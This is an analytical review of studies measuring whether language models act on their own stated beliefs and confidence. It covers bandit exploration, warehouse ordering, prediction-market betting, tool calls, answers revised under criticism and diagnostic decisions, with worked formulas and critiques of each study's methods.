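The second habit is frequency bias, or copying whichever action appears most often in the history. The researchers tested for it by writing histories that repeated the last action up to 100 times. The smallest Gemma model chose the most frequent action in 96% of cases, even when another had earned a higher reward, while the largest did so in only 14%. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain much of the knowing-doing gap, which the researchers measured in the largest model. Greediness fits the pattern better, but it describes the behaviour more than it explains it.

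Two further results suggest that the problem is specific to exploring. Models of all sizes performed much better when they had to try every button once at the start, so they could choose well once they had seen what reward each button gave. Telling the 27-billion-parameter model to prioritize untried buttons, or telling it that an infinite score beats any other, made little difference.

### A slip in execution or an unused belief

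One could object that none of this is about belief. The model has to write out a formula, calculate several scores and copy the name of the highest-scoring option into its answer. A mistake in the last step would be a clerical error, which a short program could prevent. The scoring method gives this objection some support, because the researchers judged "knowing" from the model's numbers and did not require it to name the highest one. In the printed answer, the model names green as the highest, so its choice matches its stated conclusion and contradicts only the scores it calculated.

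However, the step that fails only requires the model to recognize that infinity is greater than 1.47. Random copying errors would also be spread across many buttons, whereas about 85% of the wrong presses after correct reasoning went to the best button already tried. The model seems to have systematically favored buttons that had already given rewards, rather than slipped at random.

A more serious problem is that a UCB score combines the player's estimate of a button's reward with an allowance for what the player might learn by pressing it. On the last press of a game, that information can't improve any later choice. A player who expects 0.7 from green and 0.5 from an untried button should therefore press green, even though the untried button has an infinite score. Exploring can also use too many presses in a short game. With 20 buttons, UCB uses 20 of the 50 presses to try each one, and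 the two larger Gemma models lost less reward than UCB did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the small number of presses.

The experiment therefore shows that a model often failed to follow a rule that it had worked out correctly and been prompted to follow. It does not show how often the model picked a button that it expected to give a lower reward than another. To find out, a researcher could ask the model to estimate each button's reward just before the last press and compare the estimates with its choice.

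### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues tried to correct these habits with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter models wrote out their reasoning, pressed a button and received the reward for that button. Training adjusted the reasoning and the choice together, so it could in principle have strengthened the connection between them.

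After training, the smallest model tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons and lost less reward. When the history repeated an action no more than ten times, the model's rate of copying that action fell from 70% to 35%. It still copied heavily after many repetitions and explored less than UCB. An extra point during training for each untried button it pressed helped more, raising the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%.

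The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the largest model because the smaller ones struggled to calculate the scores, but they trained only the smaller ones. The trained models' increased exploration and higher rewards could come from better habits of choice, without a closer link between reasoning and action.

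In another of their experiments, they trained models to imitate UCB's play, in one case with the calculations written out and in the other with only the button presses. Both versions performed about as well as UCB, so the model did not need written reasoning to choose well. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* describes a method that repeatedly trains a model on its own most successful sequences of decisions, which also rewards good choices whether or not they follow from the reasoning. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that models trained to imitate UCB learned to outperform it by exploring less.

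### A smaller model whose reasoning was usually wrong

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, tried to connect reasoning and action more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about scientific papers by first writing a short plan and then carrying it out with searches and other tools. They began by training the model to imitate examples in which the plan summarised the steps that followed. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both the plan and the solution when the final answer was correct, but neither reward directly measured whether the steps had followed the plan.

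They then gave the trained and original models a three-armed version of the UCB test, again in 64 games of 50 pulls.

| | Reasoning correct | Correct arm chosen after correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.7% | 41.6% |
| Trained model | 16.5% | 50.3% |

The improvement in the last column is interesting because the training had nothing to do with bandits. However, the reasoning was hardly ever correct. Picking one of the three arms at random would be right a third of the time, so both models did worse than guessing. Having only three arms also makes the test harder in one way, because a player who follows UCB has tried them all after three pulls and must then get the square roots roughly right. By contrast, Gemma could often be correct just by writing "infinity" next to an untried button. Formatting may also have been a problem, as it was for the smaller Gemma models.

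The rates of 41.6% and 50.3% therefore come from a small and possibly unusual set of decisions, about 440 for the original model and 530 for the trained one. The two sets also differ, so the trained model may have reasoned correctly in cases where it was more inclined to choose the correct arm anyway. In five out of six decisions, the trained model had no correct conclusion to act on.

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, used a similar remedy for a different problem. They gave four models science questions with a fatal flaw, such as one about a pack of cards containing 543 clubs. The models said there was a flaw in 75% to 95% of cases when asked whether there was one, but pointed it out in only 10% to 35% when simply asked for an answer. As with the awareness question in *SimpleToM*, the right answer was always the same,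 so a model inclined to find fault would do well on the first measure. They then trained a Qwen model on its own responses to decide whether to answer or object before it began, which substantially reduced how often it answered flawed questions as if they were sound.

### Larger models running a warehouse

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested four larger models on a more realistic task, managing the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six problems could arise, including a blocked port, a failing supplier and a jump in demand, and the models saw only noisy signs of them. Each week, a model had to write down what it thought was happening and place an order. Sea freight cost $4 a unit and took three weeks, air freight cost $15, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

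The researchers, who work at the company QpiAI, compared each model's costs with those of two programs. One topped up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignored all warning signs. The other saw the same information as the models, calculated the probability of each hidden problem and simulated about 200 possible futures before ordering. The skill score is 0 for matching the first program and 1 for matching the second:

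skill = (cost of simple program − cost of model) / (cost of simple program − cost of calculating program)

Each model played 50 scenarios once. A smaller model read its weekly notes and recorded which problems it named.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks in which stock ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
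| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models recognised most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them did worse on average than a program that ignored every sign of trouble. The last column is a poor measure of the gap between recognising a problem and responding well to it, because an earlier order may have caused the shortage and the models were more likely to notice a problem in the worst weeks. It also misses overreaction, which can keep the shelves full at too high a cost. In one scenario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but then ordered 80 units when demand was about 20 a week and 117 were already on the way.

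Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed at control, meaning the choice of action, and not at working out the hidden state. However, to order well, the manager has to judge how long a problem will last as well as identify it. The calculating program knew the true probabilities, while the models had only a description in words. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly noted that the port was congested, but it placed no order because 104 units were in transit, many of them stuck behind that same port. Ordering nothing made sense given its belief that enough stock was coming, but it had failed to infer from the congestion that much of that stock would be delayed.

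Some apparent failures to act may have been sensible, because an inspection can cost more than it saves even when the model has correctly diagnosed a quality problem. GPT-5.4 never ordered a $40 inspection in 63% of the scenarios with serious quality problems, although it named the problems in its notes. In such periods about 6% of units are defective, and each costs $15 to rework. Rework on a batch of 20 is expected to cost $18, and an inspection saves more in rework than it costs only if the batch has at least 45 units. Defective units can also lead to lost sales, which strengthens the case for inspecting.

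## Bets, searches and changed answers that contradict stated confidence

The knowing-doing gap was hard to measure in the bandit and warehouse tasks because the best action was not always clear. A bet at stated odds is simpler because the odds fix the payoffs, so the best action depends only on the bettor's aim and the probability the bettor assigns to the event.

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (November 2025, revised February 2026), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues used bets, a search tool and challenges from a user to compare seven models' actions with their confidence. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since surpassed all seven. The researchers measured confidence separately from the actions, using stated probabilities, token probabilities or repeated sampling (100 samples per question),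 depending on the experiment.

### The best stake for a belief

In a prediction market, people trade Yes contracts, which pay $1 if an event happens, and No contracts, which pay $1 if it doesn't. If a Yes contract costs m dollars, the market implies a probability of m. A bettor who gives the event a probability of p should buy Yes when p is above m and No when p is below it. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely should therefore buy No when a Yes contract costs $0.90.

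The best stake depends on how the bettor values money. If every dollar is worth the same (linear utility), the bettor should stake everything on the favourable side. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same (logarithmic utility), losing everything is infinitely bad, so the bettor should hold some money back.

Suppose the bettor stakes a fraction f of a capital of 1 on Yes. Each dollar buys 1/m contracts, so a win brings a profit of (1 − m)/m per dollar staked. The expected utility is:

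U(f) = p ln(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

At the maximum, the slope is zero:

p(1 − m) / (m + f(1 − m)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the best stake, which gamblers know as the Kelly criterion:

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

With a belief of 0.8 and a price of 0.6, f is 0.2/0.4, or half the capital. A bettor with $100 stakes $50 and ends up with about $133 if the event happens and $50 if it does not. For a bet on No, the stake is (m − p)/m of the capital.

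### A coin toss and 366 forecasts

Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could do this calculation with a fair coin. The market priced heads at 0.25 or 0.75, and they told the model to maximise either linear or logarithmic utility with $100. Under logarithmic utility, the best bet at either price is about $33 on the underpriced side.

GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best bet in all four versions. GPT-4o mini and Mistral always chose the right side and were within $21 of the best stake. Llama chose the right side but missed the best stake by $33 to $50, and Gemma chose the wrong side twice. The models got these results despite an error in the prompt, which gave the stake for an example bet on No as $13.30 when the formula gives $40.

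The main experiment used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. In one conversation, the model gave its confidence that the event would happen. In a separate conversation, it was given a market price, which was 0.454 for this question, and placed a bet.

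Each model bet on the side favoured by its measured belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best stake, on average, than a stake of zero would have been.

### Why a model might bet on the opposite side

In the betting prompt, the researchers told the model to estimate the probability itself before comparing it with the price. The model could therefore have been betting sensibly on a different estimate from the one they had recorded.

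If a model forms a new estimate when it bets, how often that would reverse the bet depends on how close its recorded belief is to the market price. Suppose new estimates vary around the recorded belief with a standard deviation of 0.1. The new estimate then falls on the other side of the price 31% of the time if the recorded belief is 0.05 away from the price, but only 2% of the time if it is 0.2 away. The prompt also required a bet, so even a model that agreed with the market had to pick a side.

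However, random variation alone can't explain the GPT models' results. At worst, it would make the models bet in line with their recorded beliefs about half of the time, and they did so less often than that. Their bets were also stable, with a correlation of around 90% between the sides each model chose under linear and logarithmic utility. Something in the betting conversation must have moved the choices in a consistent direction.

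The market price is an obvious possible explanation, because it is evidence about the event. A model that gives Yes a probability of 0.8 has a reason to lower it when it sees a price of 0.6. But if it moves halfway, to 0.7, Yes is still the better side, and the best stake only falls from $50 to $25. If it fully adopts the market's estimate, it has no reason to bet. Moving towards the price can therefore explain a small stake, but not a bet on the opposite side or a result worse than betting nothing.

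An exception arises when the model treats the price as evidence independent of its own. Suppose it starts from even odds, its own information takes it to 0.4, and the price is 0.3. It should then multiply the odds, (0.4/0.6) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.29, which gives a probability of 0.22. That is below the price, so the model should bet on No, although its original belief of 0.4 was above the price and favoured Yes. Forecasters and language models rely on much of the same public information, so an update this large would seldom be justified. The prompt also warned that the market was inefficient, which is a reason to give the price less weight.

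The example in the prompt may be a less rational influence. For the revenue question, it described a trader who believed the probability was 0.10 above the price and bet $18.30 on Yes. A model that imitated the example would consistently bet on Yes, whatever it believed. Counting the bets on each side would test this. Asking the model for a probability after showing it the price, but before taking its bet, would show how much the price had changed its belief.

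Models do not always contradict themselves when they give probabilities and make decisions in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder also separated the two, but their bets were scored in points and had no market price. A bet that wins 4 points if an event happens and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking when the probability is above 20%. An instruction to act above 20%, or a statement that missing the event is four times as bad as a false alarm, should lead to the same choice. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was presented as a bet, which could reflect risk aversion. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the study, came close to the correct thresholds under all three descriptions. The contradictions in the 2025 betting experiment may therefore be largely due to its older models and its market prices.

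In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, a small pilot study (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In the same response, they bet up to 100,000 imaginary coins on each prediction at even odds. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, and 168 of the 170 predictions with stakes of at least 40,000 coins were right. The models evidently bet more when they had better grounds for their predictions. But they did not state probabilities, so the results do not show whether the stakes were the right size.

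### Deciding when to search

In Pal and colleagues' second experiment, the models answered 400 trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognised as Christian in 1592. The researchers measured the models' confidence, then asked the same questions in separate conversations and offered a search tool. In the prompt, they described the tool as reliably correct and told the models to use it only if unsure.

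How confident a model should be before it answers without searching depends on the penalty for searching. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and a search always finds the right answer but subtracts k from the score. Searching then scores 1 − k, and answering directly has an expected score equal to the model's confidence, c, so the model should search when c is below 1 − k. If k is 0.1, it should search whenever its confidence is below 0.9. The prompt specified no penalty, and Pal and colleagues point out that models may also differ in their training and in how they interpret "unsure". For their own test, Yamin and colleagues chose a design that assumes no particular utility function.

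Pal and colleagues therefore tested only whether models searched less as their confidence rose. They sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups and measured how often the model answered without searching in each. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between confidence and this rate across the groups. It is +1 if the model more often answered without searching at every step up in confidence, and −1 if it did so less often at every step.

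Most scores were positive but well below +1. The scores for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities were close to 0. Some models answered directly even when their measured confidence was near zero.

Rank correlation doesn't account for the size of the differences. A model would score +1 whether its rate of answering directly rose steadily from 50% to 59% or from 5% to 95%. Each group contained only about 40 questions, so small differences between groups could easily be due to chance. With ten groups, unrelated rankings give a correlation beyond ±0.65 about one time in twenty. A score near 0 is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores its confidence, particularly if it almost never searches.

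Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a stronger connection between confidence and behavior in a similar choice. They measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option not to answer. The earlier confidence predicted which questions the models would decline much better than the questions' difficulty or wording did. For GPT-4o, a rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. Stated confidence and token probabilities together predicted refusals better than either did alone.

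GPT-4o still applied its confidence badly. In another version, the prompt told it to ask a more knowledgeable model for help if its confidence was below a given threshold. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of 46% it was already as likely to ask for help as to answer. A model this cautious could still get a perfect score on Pal and colleagues' measure, because the measure does not depend on where the threshold lies.

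The researchers also changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly, by steering its internal activity. The model declined 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. They derived the steering direction from cases that differed in how much the model preferred its best answer to declining, so steering may have changed its preference for answering as well as its confidence.

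### Calling a tool after judging it unnecessary

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a larger benchmark of tool use and tested 18 models on it. The benchmark has 310 tasks that need outside tools (to get live data, for example), 398 that a model can do alone, such as translation, and 368 that combine the two. In one prompt, the model marked each available tool as necessary or unnecessary without starting the task. In another, it did the task and could call the tools. Li and colleagues call the first measurement "knowing" and the second "acting".

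Their gap is the percentage of tasks where only the judgement was right, minus the percentage where only the action was right. The table gives both percentages for five models.

| Model | Tool needed: only judgement right | Tool needed: only action right | No tool needed: only judgement right | No tool needed: only action right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 43.87 | 1.29 | 1.76 | 38.94 |
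| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 4.31 | 2.35 | 19.85 | 13.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.48 | 0.97 | 33.67 | 23.37 |
| GPT-5 | 20.65 | 4.84 | 38.94 | 3.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 6.13 | 2.26 | 41.96 | 8.29 |

On tasks that needed a tool, the gap was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and only 1.96 for the thinking version. Li and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model turn a correct judgement into the matching tool call. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 44.51 points, so thinking does not always have this effect.

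The standard Qwen model may have had little ability to distinguish tasks that needed a tool from tasks that didn't. It judged tools necessary for almost every task, so it was right on only 8% of the tasks that needed none. The same tendency would give it a nearly perfect score on tasks where the listed tools were necessary. Its gap of 42.58 may therefore reflect this tendency as much as a failure to act on knowledge.

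The thinking version judged more of the no-tool tasks correctly, but it often called a tool anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 94% of the no-tool tasks it had judged correctly, and GPT-5 in about 41%. These calls are wasteful, but they do not necessarily contradict the judgement. A model can consistently judge a tool unnecessary and still use it as a check, especially if the prompt does not penalize the call. Failing to call a tool that the model has correctly judged necessary is harder to defend.

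The subtraction can also hide disagreement, because tasks where only the judgement is correct can cancel out tasks where only the action is correct. On the no-tool tasks, the thinking Qwen model had a gap of 6.28 points, although on a third of the tasks one was correct and the other wrong.

### When to give up a challenged answer

In their last experiment, Pal and colleagues let a model answer a question and then told it the answer was wrong. The questions covered code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. A consistent model should keep its answer at least as often when its confidence is high as when it is low. The researchers again used ten groups and a rank correlation, which is +1 if the model kept its answer more often at every step up in confidence.

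With confidence measured from token probabilities, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.84, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 0.44. For the three open-weight models, the researchers also measured confidence by repeated sampling, and the scores sometimes changed completely:

| Model | General facts, sampling | General facts, token probability | Science, sampling | Science, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
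| Llama | 0.64 | −0.89 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Gemma | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.76 | −0.47 |

On general facts, Llama was fairly consistent by one measure and almost perfectly inconsistent by the other. Its responses to the challenge were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the researchers measured its belief. Pal and colleagues accept that perhaps none of their methods captures the belief a model relies on, if it relies on a fixed one at all.

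Asking the open-weight models to state their confidence at the end of the first answer raised the average score by 0.19 under sampling, but by only 0.01 under token probabilities. The stated confidence may have helped because it was already in the conversation when the challenge arrived.

The challenge did not indicate how reliable the user was, so there was no correct confidence level at which to yield. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) supplied this information in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked models a question with two possible answers, such as the latitude of a city, and then told them what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could vary its answer and accuracy.

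Let c be a model's confidence in its first answer and r the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first answer is right:

P(right | disagreement) = c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

The model's confidence after the adviser disagrees falls below one half when its initial confidence c is less than the adviser's accuracy r, so it should change its answer only if the adviser is more likely to be right. If the model's confidence is 0.8 and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, it should lower its confidence to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, and keep its answer.

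Gemma 3 12B gave in to opposing advice far too easily when it could not see its first answer. With advisers who were right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, it changed its answer more often than not unless its original confidence was above 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96 respectively. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-choice question provides no information, so that advice should not have changed any answers. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice raised it by about the right amount.

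The model's changes of mind were nevertheless closely related to its confidence, and it changed the answers it was most confident in least often. A model can therefore show a strong rank correlation between confidence and keeping its answers, and still abandon answers it has good reason to keep.

### Showing a model its earlier answer

Kumaran and colleagues also varied whether Gemma could see its first answer in the second turn, either leaving the answer in the conversation or replacing it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

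Part of this difference is expected, because a model that cannot see its first answer has to answer again from scratch and may give a different answer by chance, without having changed its mind. Confidence is a better test. When the adviser's answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right on average if it could not see its own answer, and 0.21 too high if it could. Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident, even though it gave no new information about the city.

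The researchers tested three explanations. One, that the model simply copies the visible answer, doesn't fit the results of an easy task about even numbers. The model changed the answer 8.8% of the time when its real answer was visible, but 74.5% of the time when the researchers replaced its correct answer with an incorrect one. Another, that text in the conversation outweighs facts the model learned in training, doesn't fit either, because the effect was about as large when the researchers invented the cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt.

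The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the model favours an answer because the answer is its own, to stay consistent with itself.

In Pal and colleagues' experiment, then, a challenged model faces two pressures that its confidence before the challenge does not measure. Seeing its own answer makes it more likely to keep that answer, while the user's disagreement pushes it to revise its belief more than the evidence justifies. A model that changes a high-confidence answer may therefore have revised its belief too far rather than overlooked it.

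### Good calibration without consistent action

Across their three experiments, Pal and colleagues found that models with better-calibrated confidence acted on it only slightly more consistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.17. Consistency correlated more strongly with task performance, at 0.51. They conclude that acting on a belief is a largely separate ability from having well-calibrated beliefs.

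These averages are uncertain because they come from at most seven models. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and only one of the sixteen correlations behind the averages did. The correlations with calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.69.

Their comparison of confidence measures is also hard to interpret because they did not test every measure on the same tasks. Sampling had the highest average consistency, at 0.61, compared with 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.36 for stated probabilities. But the researchers used sampling only for the challenged answers of the three open-weight models, and stated probabilities only for bets and searches.

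Calibration and consistency still don't always occur together. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) gives an example from a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer the king's royal status to another piece, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a single response containing both its move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

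In 62 captures, the model had given the captured piece more than a 50% chance of being the royal one, but only one of those pieces was royal. Pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be royal, so these were unusually hard cases, but the model's probabilities should have allowed for that. Given what the model believed, each capture was a reasonable attempt to win the game.

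## Medical decisions tested against the probabilities a model reports

The odds of a bet fix its payoffs, but a medical decision seldom comes with stated payoffs. If a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease and then diagnoses the disease, the decision is sensible if a missed illness is three times as bad as a false alarm, and an error if the two are equally bad. A researcher who doesn't know how the model weighs these mistakes can't tell whether the diagnosis was sensible.

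In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing a weaker claim. They ask whether any roughly rational agent, whatever its preferences, could believe the reported probability and still act as the model does.

### What a decision reveals beyond the report

A perfectly rational agent always takes the best response to its belief. The researchers also allow for one that sometimes errs or chooses at random. If U(a) is the expected utility of action a under the agent's belief, and qₐ is the probability that the agent takes that action, the agent chooses the probabilities that maximise

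Σₐ qₐ U(a) − C(q)

C is a convex penalty that leads the agent to spread its choices when two actions are almost equally good. Without it, the agent would take the best action every time.

The patient's condition can affect this agent's choice only through the agent's belief. Once a researcher knows the belief, the choice should therefore give no further information about whether the patient is ill. If p is the reported probability and a the action, the condition is:

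P(ill | p, a) = P(ill | p)

Statisticians call a summary sufficient if it keeps all the relevant information in the data. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 50 of them. Of those 50, 25 are ill, and of the other 50, only 5 are. The reports are perfectly calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But a diagnosed patient has a 50% chance of being ill, and an undiagnosed one has a 10% chance, so the model must have acted on information that its reports left out.

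This is a different fault from acting foolishly. Suppose a missed illness carries a penalty of 3 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. Someone who knew only the 30% figure would do best to diagnose all 100 patients, for a total penalty of 70 from false alarms. The model's decisions incur 25 for false alarms and 15 for missed illnesses, or 40 in total. A researcher who compared each decision with the best response to 30% would count 50 errors, even though those 50 decisions reduced the total penalty from 70 to 40.

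However, the test detects information in either direction, so a model can also fail it by making decisions that are worse than the probabilities it reports. For example, a model that diagnosed the healthier half of the patients would fail just as badly.

Neither random choice nor risk aversion can explain a failure. A random choice carries no information about the patient, and a risk-averse agent's choice still depends on the patient only through the agent's belief.

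### Choices that follow the probability

The researchers' other condition concerns how choices change as the reported probability rises. For each action, let dₐ be its value when the patient is ill minus its value when the patient is well. This number is high for diagnosing the illness and low for ruling it out. The average of dₐ over the agent's choices,

m(p) = Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ

must never fall as p rises. In other words, a higher probability of illness should shift choices towards the actions that illness favours.

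With only two actions, the condition is easy to check. Suppose a model diagnoses 20% of patients when it reports a low probability of disease, 60% when it reports a middling one, and 30% when it reports a high one. No fixed set of preferences fits this pattern, because the share of diagnoses rises and then falls as the reported probability increases.

The researchers sorted the reports into five groups from low to high and searched for the values of dₐ that made the choices look most orderly. Their score is the smallest increase in m between neighbouring groups whose choices differed. A positive score means that choices shifted steadily, and a negative one means that no preferences could explain them.

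### Four diagnoses and the option to defer

The researchers used four diagnostic tasks. The cases of structural heart disease came from heart records at Columbia University Medical Center, and the cases of diabetes or prediabetes came from a large US telephone survey. The other two tasks, fever and colic in children, used realistic cases generated from networks of linked probabilities that a specialist in paediatrics had built. Each task had 200 cases, which the researchers ran five times.

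The models tested were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. In one conversation, the model read a short description of a patient, such as a man aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram, and reported the probability that the patient had the disease. In a separate conversation, it read the same description and said whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. Saying that it could not decide counted as deferring.

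Deferring can be the best choice at intermediate probabilities. If deferring carries a penalty of 0.5 and the mistakes carry penalties of 3 and 1 as before, the best policy is to diagnose above 50%, rule the disease out below about 17% and defer in between. The researchers gave no penalties, so each model had to supply its own.

### Every pair failed one test

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. The researchers estimated conditional mutual information, which is zero when the action adds no information beyond the report, and every confidence interval lay above zero.

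The researchers trained a standard statistical model to predict the patient's true condition, first from the reported probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table gives the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error of the predictions.

| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
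| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

By this measure, only 8 of the 16 pairs showed a clear improvement. The two measures may disagree partly because of how the researchers calculated the intervals for mutual information. They resampled their data, which creates exact duplicates, and duplicates can inflate an estimate that depends on the distance between neighbouring points. Shuffling the actions among patients with similar reports would show what estimate the method produces when there is no effect to detect.

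Yamin, Tang and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, and that these models' reports are imperfect but informative summaries of what they act on. The averages support this, although they don't distinguish GPT-5 from DeepSeek-R1, and diabetes alone accounts for more than half of the gap between Llama and GPT-5 at high reasoning. Wilder, one of the researchers, later wrote in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that strong models are "pretty close (though not 100%)" to satisfying such conditions.

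However, a small reduction in squared error can correspond to a sizeable difference in how often diagnosed and undiagnosed patients are ill. In the example of the 100 patients, knowing the decision cuts the squared error from 0.21 to 0.17, or by 19%. A 5% cut would still mean that about 40% of the diagnosed patients were ill, compared with 20% of the others, although the model had reported a 30% probability for each of them.

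Some of the lowest figures may also be poor evidence of how complete the report was. A model that always takes the same action passes the sufficiency test automatically, because a constant action carries no information. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026), a follow-up that used the same tasks and models, found that the models almost always deferred in some settings. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning probably did so for diabetes, where its action improved the prediction by 0.0%.

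The models did better on the monotonicity test. In 9 of the 16 pairs, choices shifted strictly towards the actions that a higher probability favours. In 6 more, the results were compatible with no shift between some groups. Only Llama on the fever task violated the condition, and its score of −0.011 was barely below zero. Results were weakest on the diabetes task, where no model had a clearly positive score. As in the example, a model can easily pass this test and fail the other, because its choices can generally follow the reported probability while still differing between patients with the same reported probability.

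### Noisy reports or missing information

The model had only the description of each patient, so any extra information in its decision must have come from there. It may have used a detail in deciding that it neglected in estimating the probability. Or its reports may simply have been noisy, since the reported probabilities varied by about 0.1 when the researchers repeated the same question. A model could hold one steady belief about each patient, report it with an error of that size and act on the belief itself. Its decisions would then contain information missing from its reports, even if every decision was a best response to that belief.

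Poor calibration doesn't explain why the actions contain information that the reported probabilities lack. When the researchers adjusted the probabilities to match the actual frequency of disease and repeated the test, this extra information increased in 15 of the 16 pairs. The adjustment can't separate cases that the model gave the same probability. It can also give the same probability to cases that originally had slightly different ones, which leaves more information that only the actions contain.

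Smolin and Wilder tested the noise explanation more directly in September 2026, with newer models. They inferred a single belief from 16 answers about each case, then measured how much a decision still revealed about whether the condition was present, beyond what that belief already showed. For the most capable models, this remainder averaged less than 5% of the condition's overall frequency. The same measure would be 33% for the 100 patients in the example. This suggests that much of what a single report leaves out is noise around one consistent belief. However, the 16 answers included the decision being tested, so the remainder is smaller than it would be if the belief had been inferred from the other answers alone.

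Most of the noise seems to be in the probabilities that models report. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each clinical case to 12 models ten times, and 11 of them gave the same recommendation every time in at least half of the cases. A single stated probability can still be more useful than a few yes-or-no decisions because it distinguishes 30% from 45%. In *TRIAGE* (2026), a study of clinical risk prediction, it took around 30 yes-or-no answers from a model for their average to become a better risk score than one stated probability.

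How a researcher asks for a probability also affects how complete the report is. In the follow-up, Yamin and colleagues added to the question how serious each mistake would be. For three of the four models, the report then left out more of what the decisions revealed, and Llama's probabilities moved by 0.22, about twice as much as when the question was repeated unchanged. Llama's reports had shifted by a similar amount in the February study, when the prompt said they would be scored by squared error. An honest report gets the best expected score under that rule, so the announcement was no reason for Llama's answers to change.

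### What passing would not prove

Yamin, Tang and colleagues proved that their two conditions are all that anyone can test without examining a model's internals or assuming anything about its preferences. If both hold, some roughly rational agent who sincerely believed the reported probabilities would have produced exactly the same data, but the model itself may not be such an agent.

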